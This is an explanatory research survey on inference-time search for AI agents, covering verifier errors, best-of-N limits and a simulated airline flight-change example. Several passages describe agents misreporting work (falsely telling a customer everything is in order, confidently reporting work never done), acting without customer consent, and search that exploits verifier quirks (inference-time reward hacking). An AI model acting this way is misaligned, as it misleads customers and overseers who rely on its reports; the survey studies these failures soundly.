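# Inference-time search for AI agents on tasks without a cheap correctness check

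## How search works in mathematics and what agent tasks lack

Inference-time search is a family of methods for getting better work out of a trained AI model without changing the model. A program has the model produce several outputs, or several options at each step, and keeps the best. Many papers call this test-time scaling because the extra computing happens each time the model is used. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, sort the methods by whether the model produces the alternatives in parallel, in sequence with each building on the last, or in a mixture of the two. All of these methods need a way to tell good alternatives from bad ones.

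Researchers developed most of these methods on mathematics problems and now apply them to agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as a tool call, reads the result and acts again. Its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a file system, a website, a database or a customer. Much agent work has no easy way to check whether the result is correct, so it is unclear how much of the success in mathematics will carry over to agents.

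### An agent that changes a flight

Suppose an airline runs a chat agent that can look up reservations, search for flights and write to the booking database, and that has the airline's policy in front of it. A customer who bought a basic economy ticket this morning wants to fly a day later. The setting comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. Under the benchmark's airline policy, which *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reprints, the agent may not change a basic economy flight, but it may change the cabin class of any reservation and cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. Before it changes a booking, it must also list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer, a rule from the policy of the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025).

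If the agent runs four times on this request, it might respond in four different ways. In the first run, it politely refuses. In the second, it cancels the ticket and books a new one for the next day. In the third, it upgrades the ticket to ordinary economy, which allows changes, and then changes the flight. In the fourth, it cancels the ticket, books the wrong date and tells the customer that everything is in order.

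An attempt is one complete run, from instruction to final result, and a trajectory is the written record of its actions and observations. The ground truth is whether the agent did the task correctly, as a trusted test or expert would establish. A verifier is any procedure that estimates the ground truth, whether a program, a trained model or a prompted model. A selector picks one option among several, usually using a verifier. Best-of-N means producing N options and keeping the one the selector picks.

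Best-of-N has two bounds: pass@1, the share of tasks that a single attempt solves, and coverage, the share that at least one of N attempts solves. No selector can exceed coverage, because it can only choose among the N attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p = 1/3$, four attempts include a success about 80% of the time.

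Agents do fail intermittently. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, the 2024 model GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was about 25%. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports that the later GPT-5 scored 60% on the airline tasks of the successor benchmark. A single retry would presumably succeed on some of the failed tasks, but this helps only if there is a way to recognise the successful attempt.

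### Majority voting

The simplest selector needs no verifier at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled many worked solutions to the same problem, with some randomness so that the reasoning varied, and extracted the final answer from each. The most frequent answer wins:

$$a_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a)$$

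The vote reduces $m$ solutions to one answer. The idea is that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. With 40 samples per problem, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. It required no training and no second model, because checking whether two numbers are equal takes almost no computation.

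Majority voting still works, and its limits are now fairly well measured. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 recent contest questions to three open reasoning models. A vote over 16 responses was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 was right in 87.7%. A perfect selector could therefore have added about nine points. In more than half of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 responses was correct.

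Voting can help even less with stronger models. Answers on the American law school admission test (LSAT) are multiple choice, so they are as easy to compare as numbers. But *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that when frontier models got a question wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. Voting recovered 18 of 1,037 questions for GPT-5.

### Outcome reward models

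An outcome reward model is trained to score finished attempts. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early and influential one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They briefly trained a generator on the GSM8K training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the known one. They then trained a second model to predict those labels. At test time, the second model estimates the probability that each of 100 candidate solutions to a new problem is correct, and the program returns the candidate with the highest score.

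The gain was about as large as that from a model 30 times the size. The method was practical because labelling was automatic. String comparison produced about 750,000 labels from 7,500 training problems, and nobody had to read a solution. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that a solution could reach the right number by bad reasoning and still be labelled correct. They also found that accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400 and then fell, because the larger pool contained too many wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

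Checking the final answer is of little use when the task is to write a proof, because a proof can reach a true conclusion despite a hidden gap in its reasoning. Much recent work therefore trains models to grade whole proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a search in which one model both writes and checks proofs, starting with 64 proofs per problem and analysing each 64 times. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system entered in the 2026 Olympiad that started with 384 proof attempts per problem. The system accepted a proof only when 16 separate judgments all called it complete and correct. If no proof passed, it used the verifiers' criticisms to revise the most promising ones and tried again. It won gold with 30 points out of 42.

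The official graders gave the proofs for two of the problems one point each. The system's own verifiers and an independent panel of models both rated those proofs higher, putting the total at roughly 32. The overestimate was only two points, but both groups made it on the same two problems, which Moshkov and colleagues interpret as a blind spot common to model-based verification.

The run used about 2.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 4,800 GPU-hours. "Cheap" in mathematics therefore means that the system can make thousands of judgments without asking a person or affecting anything outside the computer, even if the computing bill is large.

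### Process reward models

A process reward model takes a problem, the steps attempted so far and the newest step, and outputs a score for the newest step. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues (2023) with first demonstrating that checking steps this way improves mathematical reasoning. Their labels came from human annotators, who went through solutions step by step.

Labelling steps by hand is slow, and later projects found ways to avoid it. In the most common method, a program takes a partial solution and has the model complete it many times. If many of the completions reach the known answer, the last step was probably sound. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that these labels estimate how likely the solution is to end well from that step, whereas a human annotator marks whether the step itself is correct.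 A wrong step that the model usually repairs later can therefore get a good score from the automatic method and a bad one from an annotator.

According to the same survey, process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at selecting among long chains of reasoning when the step labels are reliable. A half-finished solution is only text, so a program can easily paste it into a hundred fresh prompts and get a hundred independent continuations.

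### Tree search over reasoning steps

A program that can score unfinished solutions can choose among them before they are complete. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this on 500 competition problems, all with the same process reward model. In beam search, the program samples a number of candidate first steps, keeps the few with the highest scores, samples continuations of those, and repeats until it has complete solutions. Lookahead search works the same way, except that the program scores each step by running the solution several steps further and using the score found there. Both methods produce a small set of finished solutions, and the verifier chooses among them.

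Beam search beat plain best-of-N with little compute but fell behind with a lot. Lookahead generally did worse than both with the same amount of compute. Question difficulty explains much of this. On easy questions, more beam search lowered accuracy, apparently because the search had begun to exploit quirks of the verifier, and some of the selected solutions were padded with repetitive steps or only a line or two long. Beam search did better than best-of-N on questions of medium difficulty, and no method helped much on the hardest. When Snell and colleagues chose the method according to difficulty, they came close to best-of-N's accuracy with as little as a quarter of the compute.

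Recent proof systems focus more on revising whole drafts. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) cites evidence from the 2025 Olympiad that picking the best of many independent proofs can work far less well than repeatedly checking a proof, finding its gaps and repairing them.

### Formal proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people and machines write mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every inference. Given a formal statement and a proposed proof, Lean either accepts the proof or reports an error. The check needs no known answer or training data, and its verdict for a given formal statement is virtually certain. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

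Exact checking with Lean or specialised geometry software let systems search enormous numbers of branches and produce their own training data. Moshkov and colleagues recount that two such systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together finished one point short of gold at the 2024 Olympiad. Exact checking can also be used to train a verifier. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains one on step labels grounded in Lean. This verifier reads only ordinary mathematical prose, so after training it works without Lean, taking less compute but sometimes making mistakes.

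### No answer key in mathematics either

In a mathematics benchmark, the experimenters know the answers and use them to compute the score. Neither the model nor the selector has those answers while it works, so search in mathematics doesn't work by checking attempts against known answers.

Snell and colleagues first sorted their questions by difficulty using the true answers. They noted that a checker with the true answers is "unavailable at deployment" and repeated the sorting with a learned verifier's scores. The Olympiad verifiers of Moshkov and colleagues also worked without reference solutions. The flight agent has no reference solution either, because *τ-bench* stores the correct database changes in an annotation that the agent cannot see.

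A mathematics system has four advantages that an agent has only in weaker form. Its answers are easy to compare, and its verifiers have learned from many problems with known answers. It has an exact checker for formal proofs. Its work is text, which a program can copy and abandon freely.

Agent attempts are harder to compare than answers to a math problem. The four flight attempts ended in four different conversations and at least three different database states, and none produced a final number. One could compare the database states, but two good attempts may differ in the seat or the payment card, while two bad ones may match because both refused the request. To remove such differences, Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible, and ran each retail task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities. Real customers' requests are not edited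 this way, so they may have more than one good outcome.

Four attempts by one model may also agree only because the model always interprets the policy the same way. Cao found that Kimi-K2-Thinking tended to refuse workarounds that other models attempted, and that GPT-5 was the most likely to try them. Anyone who wants to vote among agent attempts must first decide what counts as agreement.

Agent tasks provide few labels for training a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs on 7,500 problems with known answers, while the airline part of *τ-bench* has 50 tasks, each annotated by hand. A verifier trained on one airline's tasks may not help much with another's, since Liu and colleagues report that reward models still perform poorly when the domain or difficulty of the questions shifts.

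Labels for single steps are harder still to obtain. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of one agent action is less clear-cut than that of a step in mathematics and has to be estimated from what eventually happens. For example, cancelling a customer's ticket is right if she agreed and the new booking goes through, but a mistake if the flight she wanted is full. Process reward models for tool use have to deal with this difficulty.

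The airline in *τ-bench* has no equivalent of Lean, only booking software that enforces some of its rules. The software returns an error if the agent uses a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. But the agent decides how many bags the customer must pay for, and the software accepts a wrong number. The rules that the software does not enforce are written only in prose, which does not cover every case.

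Cao went through the successor benchmark's airline policy clause by clause and found 15 places where a competent agent could justify more than one action. Seven of the 50 tasks depended on one of these places. The upgraded ticket in the example is such a case, because the policy allows changing the cabin and changing an economy flight, but no clause covers doing one in order to do the other. Cancelling in order to rebook is another. Yao and colleagues had used it to illustrate good service, but Cao judges that an agent could defensibly try it or refuse it. When the benchmark's maintainers revised their tasks, they permitted the upgrade route in one task and ruled it out in another. A checker can be no more exact than the policy it checks, and the policy doesn't settle these cases.

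The last advantage may matter most for search. Beam search discards nearly everything it starts. An agent can do the same in a simulator, because the program can reset the database and restart the conversation. On a live booking system, an agent that cancels a ticket to explore a second option gives up the seat, and someone else may buy it before the agent can go back. The agent also can't hold four separate conversations with a real customer and keep only the best, because she would remember all of them.

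In *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) tried the mathematical methods under such conditions. They used the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, and prompted models served as the verifiers.

| Method, with four options sampled | GAIA questions solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 55.8% |
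| Best-of-N over complete attempts | 63.0% |
| Best-of-N at each step | 58.8% |
| Beam search | 57.0% |
| Tree search over separate subtrees | 55.8% |

The simplest method gained the most. Beam search answered about two more of the 165 questions correctly, which could easily be luck, and the more elaborate tree search gained nothing. The team attributes this to the verifier, which was not accurate enough to guide searches that rely on it at each step.

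Coverage with four attempts was 69.1%, so best-of-N closed a little over half of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect selector. This fraction is the share of headroom recovered, which is the selector's gain over pass@1 divided by the gap between pass@1 and coverage. It allows a rough comparison between selectors that start from different models. GAIA is also a fairly easy test because, unlike the flight change, its tasks mostly involve looking things up and end in answers that a program can compare.

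### Grades of checkability

Tasks vary in how easily their results can be checked for correctness, and a check can fall short in several ways. Most of these apply to the flight change.

Some checks are partial. Yao and colleagues score an attempt by comparing the final database with the correct one and looking for required facts in the agent's messages. This is quick and objective, but they say that passing may not be sufficient. For example, an agent that never asked for the customer's consent can still leave the database in the right state. The gap remains in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses airline tasks from the successor to their benchmark and has a language model score policy compliance, but gives that score zero weight in the result. A selector that relied on such a check would favour an attempt that passes, even if the agent was rude or acted without authorisation. Outside a benchmark,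 even this partial check is unavailable, because nobody has prepared the correct final database in advance.

Other checks are complete but expensive. An experienced supervisor could compare the conversation with the policy and give a reliable verdict. A company could afford one such verdict, but not one for each of 64 candidates every time a customer writes in. The same problem arises in the hardest mathematics, where expert graders are scarce and the search must rely on models' judgment.

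A check that takes no extra work can still be too slow to help an agent choose among its attempts. If the agent books a flight for the wrong date, the airline will find out when the customer complains, perhaps weeks later. The complaint can help train the next verifier, but by then the agent has already made its choice.

Other checks are possible only after an irreversible act. The booking system shows immediately, and with perfect accuracy, whether the new reservation went through, but the agent can check the cancel-and-rebook plan this way only by carrying it out, and by then it has already cancelled the old ticket. Until then, a selector can rely only on predictions.

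Finally, a check can be missing because even an expert could not derive one from the existing rules. No one can check the upgrade-then-change attempt until the airline decides what its policy means, so more computing or a better verifier would not help. Cao proposes settling such points in the policy itself, where one clarifying sentence would cover every future case.

Coding with good tests is near the mathematical end of this range. An agent can work in a copy of the code, run the tests, get an exact pass or fail for each one, and delete the copy if the result is poor, all without changing anything outside it. Fifty more copies require only more computing. Yao and colleagues say it makes sense to ask whether any of several attempts succeeds for code with unit tests, but for customer service they ask whether all of them do. However, a program can pass every test and still mishandle a case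 that nobody thought to test, and a project whose tests cover too little belongs with the tasks that have only a partial check.

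## How verifier errors limit the gain from search

The checks available for agent work accept some wrong attempts (false passes) and reject some correct ones (false fails). A verifier that reads only the flight agent's closing message might accept an attempt that booked the wrong date, because the agent told the customer that everything was in order. Another verifier might reject cancel-and-rebook because it looks nothing like an ordinary flight change, even if the airline allows it. If both error rates are known, simple arithmetic gives the upper limit on what best-of-N can achieve.

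### The arithmetic

Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time, and a verifier passes 90% of its correct attempts and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 300 are correct, and 270 of those pass. Of the 700 wrong attempts, 140 pass. If the selector picks one of the 410 passing attempts at random, it picks a correct one 66% of the time. With 10,000 attempts, all of these counts grow tenfold, so the success rate is still 66%.

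In general, let an attempt be correct with probability $p$, and let the verifier pass correct attempts with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. As the number of attempts grows, success tends to

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

while coverage, $1-(1-p)^N$, tends to 1. For a finite number of attempts, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact figure. Write $s = pt + (1-p)f$ for the chance that an attempt passes. Then

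$$S_N = \frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that a passing attempt is correct, and the bracketed term is the chance that at least one attempt passes. More attempts raise only the bracketed term. With five attempts in the example, at least one passes 93% of the time, which gives a success rate of 61%. If the selector submits a random attempt when none pass, the success rate rises to about 62%.

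If the agent solves a hard task 2% of the time, 20 of 1,000 attempts are correct. The same verifier passes 18 of those, but it also passes 196 of the 980 wrong ones.

| | Solved 30% of the time | Solved 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, five attempts | 83% | 10% |
| Delivered success, five attempts | 62% | 6% |
| Coverage, unlimited attempts | 100% | 100% |
| Delivered success, unlimited attempts | 66% | 8% |

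Before checking, the odds that an attempt is correct are $p/(1-p)$. A pass multiplies them by $t/f$, which is 4.5 here, whatever the task and however many attempts the agent makes. On the easier task, a pass raises the odds from 3:7 to about 2:1. On the hard task, the kind where help from search is most wanted, it raises them from 1:49 to only about 1:11. For a passing attempt there to be as likely right as wrong, the verifier would have to pass fewer than 2% of wrong attempts.

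False fails lower the limit much less than false passes do, because an agent that loses a good attempt to a false fail can make another. In the example, removing all the false fails raises the limit from 66% to only 68%, while removing all the false passes raises it to 100%. False fails do matter when the agent has only one attempt. In coding-agent runs that Iyengar analysed, filtering a single attempt through a model-based verifier cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because a rejected patch left nothing to submit.

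### Coverage and selection in real data

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, with the share for which the selected answer was correct. They drew 10,000 solutions to each of 128 competition problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried three ways to select an answer: a majority vote, the top score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

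To check whether the extra correct answers were lucky guesses, which no verifier could recognise, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions that reached the right number on easier word problems. More than 90% of them contained sound reasoning that a better verifier might have detected, even on problems that the model rarely solved.

The best-known result in "Large Language Monkeys" comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. An open model resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. But these figures measure coverage, the share of issues for which at least one patch passed the benchmark's own tests. A developer without such tests couldn't pick out the good patches. For 11.3% of the issues, even the benchmark's tests produced different results on the same patch.

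### Errors that go together

The arithmetic above applies to a single task. Using it with the average success rate for a whole benchmark gives overly optimistic results, because tasks differ in difficulty. In the data of Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would give 96% coverage. Iyengar found that coverage was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

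Delivered success is also lower when the agent's success rate varies across tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds on 58% of attempts at half of its tasks and 2% of attempts at the other half. Its average success rate is still 30%, but the limit on delivered success with the same verifier is 47%, compared with 66% when the success rate is 30% on every task.

With a mixture like this, a later pass is also less likely to be correct. If the agent retries until something passes, a pass on the first attempt is correct 66% of the time. A pass after five rejections is correct about 15% of the time, because five rejections are strong evidence that the task is one of the hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this for tasks on which only one sample in N passes, and reports that the share of false passes in its own data rose with the number of samples needed.

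A majority vote over repeated judgments does little to reduce verifier errors, because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. If nine judgments of each attempt were independent, the vote would cut false passes from 20% to 2%, and the limit in the first example would rise from 66% to about 96%. But when Iyengar looked at eight language-model judges on 500 mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Going from one judgment to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio $t/f$ fell slightly, and success barely changed.

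On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points with 64 samples. Extra judgments raise the limit only if they improve $t/f$, which has to be measured for each kind of task.

Using a second model to generate some of the attempts has a similar problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same mathematics problems, so an even mix of the two gained 1.6 points instead of the 5 it would have gained if their failures were independent.

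Verifier errors that cluster on certain tasks can raise the average limit as well as lower it. In the first example, if the verifier accepted every wrong attempt on a fifth of the tasks and rejected every one on the rest, the average limit would be about 86% instead of 66%. But search wouldn't help on that fifth, and without ground truth nobody would know which tasks those were.

### Weak models and unlimited retries

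Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argued in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when a verifier has false passes, a weak model that retries until an attempt passes cannot be more accurate than the share of its passing attempts that are correct. If a strong model's single-attempt accuracy is higher than that share, no number of retries will let the weak model match it. This argument countered hopes, raised by the steady growth of coverage, that a cheap model could match an expensive one with enough attempts.

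The argument was tested on two sets of short Python tasks, with the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites as the ground truth. Weaker models were more likely than stronger ones to write programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suites. Several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

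Stroebl and colleagues also considered tasks where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, such as when an agent might cancel the wrong ticket. Under the formula for $S_N$, more attempts never lower the success rate on a task, but they can lower the net benefit. If a wrong answer does $c$ times as much harm as a right one does good, a passing attempt is worth submitting only when its chance of being correct exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 80% when $c = 4$. Attempts that pass late in the search usually fall below this threshold, so it is better to stop early. In their experiments with $c = 4$, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. When $c$ was high enough, it was zero. The share of false passes rose much faster with N for some models than for others, and they could not explain why.

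Iyengar repeated part of this work in 2026 and found that, across 17 models on one of the two Python sets, the verifier's false-pass rate rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This rate is the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues reported the share of passing programs that are wrong, so both results can hold even though they seem opposed. Strong models make subtler mistakes that get past the tests more often, but they make far fewer mistakes. For example, suppose the tests accept every correct program, and the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With Iyengar's false-pass rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

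A verifier's error rate measured with last year's agent may be too low for this year's. If the verifier gives scores, resetting its passing threshold for each agent can partly fix this, but a fixed test suite has no threshold to reset. Iyengar compared a large and a small Llama model under 19 reward models, and for 16 of them the large model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often. The difference disappeared after he reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

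The arithmetic in the 2024 argument is correct, but it doesn't determine how many attempts to make in a given case. Iyengar proposes labeling a small pilot, estimating $p$, $t$ and $f$ from it, and computing the best plan for the budget. On tasks outside the pilot, this method came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one case. For the coding agents, the best plan used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter filter with four or more. The pilot needs true labels, which requires a trustworthy verdict on at least a few dozen tasks.

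### Picking the highest score

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the selector takes the attempt with the highest score. Each score reflects both the attempt's quality and the verifier's error, so the top-scoring attempts in a large pool include those with large positive errors. Auction theorists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

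Suppose correct attempts score 1 on average and wrong ones 0, both with random error of standard deviation 1. If one correct attempt competes with 100 wrong ones, the best wrong one will score about 2.5, and the correct one will usually lose. The largest of $k$ errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ grows slowly, roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$, so a small improvement in the scorer allows a much larger pool. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar limit for the width of a beam search, the number of partial solutions it keeps at each step. The largest useful width grows exponentially with $(\Delta/\sigma)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the average advantage of correct paths over incorrect ones. When the paper scored paths by the probability the model assigned to its own text, the useful width was 1, so search did not help. A process reward model allowed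 much wider searches with the same generators.

Random error alone doesn't make best-of-N worse as N grows, though. In the example, correct attempts are a fixed share of the pool, so a larger N also gives them more chances at a high score, and they get most of the very highest scores. Iyengar shows that as N grows, the success rate of best-of-N approaches the share of correct attempts at the very top of the score range, so it falls when wrong attempts are overrepresented there.

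Accuracy can fall as N grows if the verifier scores wrong attempts less consistently than correct ones. Suppose correct attempts still average 1 and wrong attempts 0, but the scores of wrong attempts spread twice as widely, and 30% of attempts are correct. Then an attempt that scores 2 is correct 46% of the time, while one that scores 4 is correct only 7% of the time. As N grows, the winning score rises from around 2 to around 4, so the chosen attempt is less likely to be correct. An agent's wrong attempts could follow this pattern. Most are visibly bad, but a few confidently report work that the agent never did, and those may score higher than an honest account of a job done adequately. With the outcome reward model of Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy declined in the largest pools.

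Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, worked out the shape of the curve. They replace each score by its percentile $u$ among the model's outputs. If $r(u)$ is the average true quality at that percentile, best-of-N delivers

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

because $N u^{N-1}$ is how the highest of N random percentiles is distributed. As N grows, the weight moves towards $u=1$, so the result depends more and more on the quality of the attempts with the very best scores. They conclude that the curve has at most one turning point. Quality may improve steadily, decline from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

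The title of their theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, which also allows for steady improvement. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, which seems too general, because the curve could turn more than once if quality had two separate peaks along the score range. The result does hold when quality rises with the score and then drops near the top, which is the case that matters here.

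Verifier errors can do harm even when they are confined to a small range of scores. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the scores accurate except in the top few percent, where they reversed the relation between score and quality. If the reversed region is the top 5%, the highest-scoring of ten attempts falls inside it 40% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 does so 92% of the time. A selector that looks excellent in tests with four attempts may therefore be harmful with 50.

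Their other experiment used trained reward models. A larger reward model served as the ground truth and labelled pairs of responses, and much smaller models were trained on those labels, a quarter of which were wrong in some runs. Each small model then chose the best of N responses per prompt, with N as high as 12,600. In some runs true quality rose and then fell as N grew. In others selection lowered it from the start, so it was best not to select at all. The experiment shows that this pattern arises with trained verifiers, but the generator had only 1.4 billion parameters and wrote chat responses, so we can't use the results to predict the N at which it would appear for an agent.

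### Limiting or softening the choice

The simplest remedy is to stop at the number of attempts, N, where true quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm estimates this N from a sample of outputs with both verifier scores and true scores. They also study a softer rule, in which the selector draws attempt $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the attempt's verifier score. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the experiment with the reversed top 5%, the soft rule with the best $\lambda$ beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% from roughly 50 attempts upwards. A third option draws the number of attempts from a Poisson distribution. This gives nearly the best possible quality for a given departure from the model's usual output, and leaves only one setting to tune.

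Softening protects against verifier errors. If every score were the true probability that an attempt is correct, it would be best to pick the highest-scoring attempt, and any randomness would lower expected accuracy. The right amount of softening depends on how wrong the verifier is, so HedgeTune needs true scores to set $\lambda$, just as it does to set N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a different safeguard from reinforcement learning, called pessimism, which lowers uncertain estimates.

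*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the soft approach while the model is still reasoning. The program proposes a next step and accepts it with a probability that depends on two scores, one for whether the step looks correct and one for whether the solution seems likely to succeed from there. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it draws one of the five at random, favouring those with better scores. It builds several solutions independently this way and picks the final answer by majority vote. Beam search would steer all the solutions towards whatever the verifier scores highest, which may be a shared mistake. Across five sets of questions in mathematics, science, logic and common sense, the method had higher average accuracy than plain voting or beam search. The final vote requires short answers that a program can compare, which all of these questions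 have.

### Combining verifiers, and the share of headroom recovered

The other way to raise the ceiling is to improve $t/f$ by combining verifiers that make different mistakes. *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) uses a panel of prompted models, each checking a different aspect of a candidate, and selects the candidate with the most approvals. Every vote counts equally, so inaccurate verifiers have as much influence as accurate ones. On mathematics, the method beat both a majority vote and a reward model for most generators, but for GPT-4o the reward model scored 80.7% and the panel 76.3%.

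*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) weights the verifiers without using any true labels. If verifiers err independently, they agree only because their verdicts all depend on whether the response is correct, so those that agree more with the rest are probably more accurate. Real verifiers share errors, so the method first chooses score cut-offs that make the verdicts look as independent as possible. It then estimates each verifier's $t$ and $f$ from the pattern of agreement, uses them to estimate the probability that each response is correct, and fits a weighted combination of the verifiers to those probabilities. The method assumes that most of the verifiers are better than chance.

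The share of headroom recovered is the fraction of the gap between pass@1 and coverage that a selector closes. It puts results like these on one scale, where a random choice scores 0, a perfect selector scores 1, and one that does worse than chance scores below 0. The shares below come from Lee and colleagues' figures, with 100 responses per question for the Llama models and 50 for Gemini.

| Generator and questions | pass@1 | Delivered | Coverage | Share recovered |
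|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 91.4% | 92.0% | 97% |
| Llama 70B, GPQA Diamond | 42.3% | 64.4% | 75.3% | 67% |
| Llama 8B, MATH500 | 49.9% | 83.9% | 99.2% | 69% |
| Llama 8B, GPQA Diamond | 28.3% | 42.7% | 95.0% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 54.3% | 100% | 5% |

These results are consistent with the limit described by Stroebl and colleagues, which applies to a given verifier. A better verifier has a higher limit, and combining verifiers gained 22 points for the 70B model on GPQA Diamond. But the last row, with a strong generator on expert questions, is closest to current practice, and seven verifiers together gained about two points there. A plain average of their scores did slightly worse than a random choice.

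The last row shows 100% because Lee and colleagues left out questions that no response answered correctly. GPQA is multiple choice, so a model that guesses will get almost every question right at least once in 100 tries. Much of the 8B model's 95% coverage probably comes from such lucky guesses, and no verifier could be expected to pick them out by recognising good reasoning.

The share of headroom recovered also depends on N, because coverage keeps growing after delivered success levels off. For the hard task at the start of this section, with the same agent and verifier, the selector recovers 52% of the headroom with five attempts and about 7% with an unlimited number.

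## Generating alternatives when actions change the world

The arithmetic of verifier errors applies to an existing pool of attempts. An agent has to act to produce that pool, and some of its actions, such as sending an email or buying a ticket, can't be undone by any program. How much this matters depends on where the search branches. The search can branch by running the whole task several times, returning to earlier states and continuing differently, choosing among several proposed actions at each turn, or predicting each action's effects and exploring only the predictions.

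| Where the search branches | What the program needs | If an action cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts | N separate environments | Every attempt may carry it out |
| Earlier states | Saved states, or a reset and a replay | The search can no longer return to the states before it |
| Single turns | One environment | It happens once, if the selector picks it |
| Imagined futures | One environment and a model that predicts its responses | It happens once, after a prediction of its effects |

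### Whole attempts

Choosing among N complete attempts requires N environments that do not affect one another. On the airline's live system, the flight agent's second attempt would start from whatever the first one left behind, and the customer might end up with two tickets. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for agents that work on a user's own computer. There is only one of these computers, so it is unclear where the other copies would come from.

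Some tasks don't have this problem because only the last action affects anyone else. A coding agent can write four patches in four copies of a project and submit one, and an agent that answers emails can write four drafts and send one. Canceling and rebooking a flight doesn't work this way, because the later steps depend on how the airline's system responds to the earlier ones.

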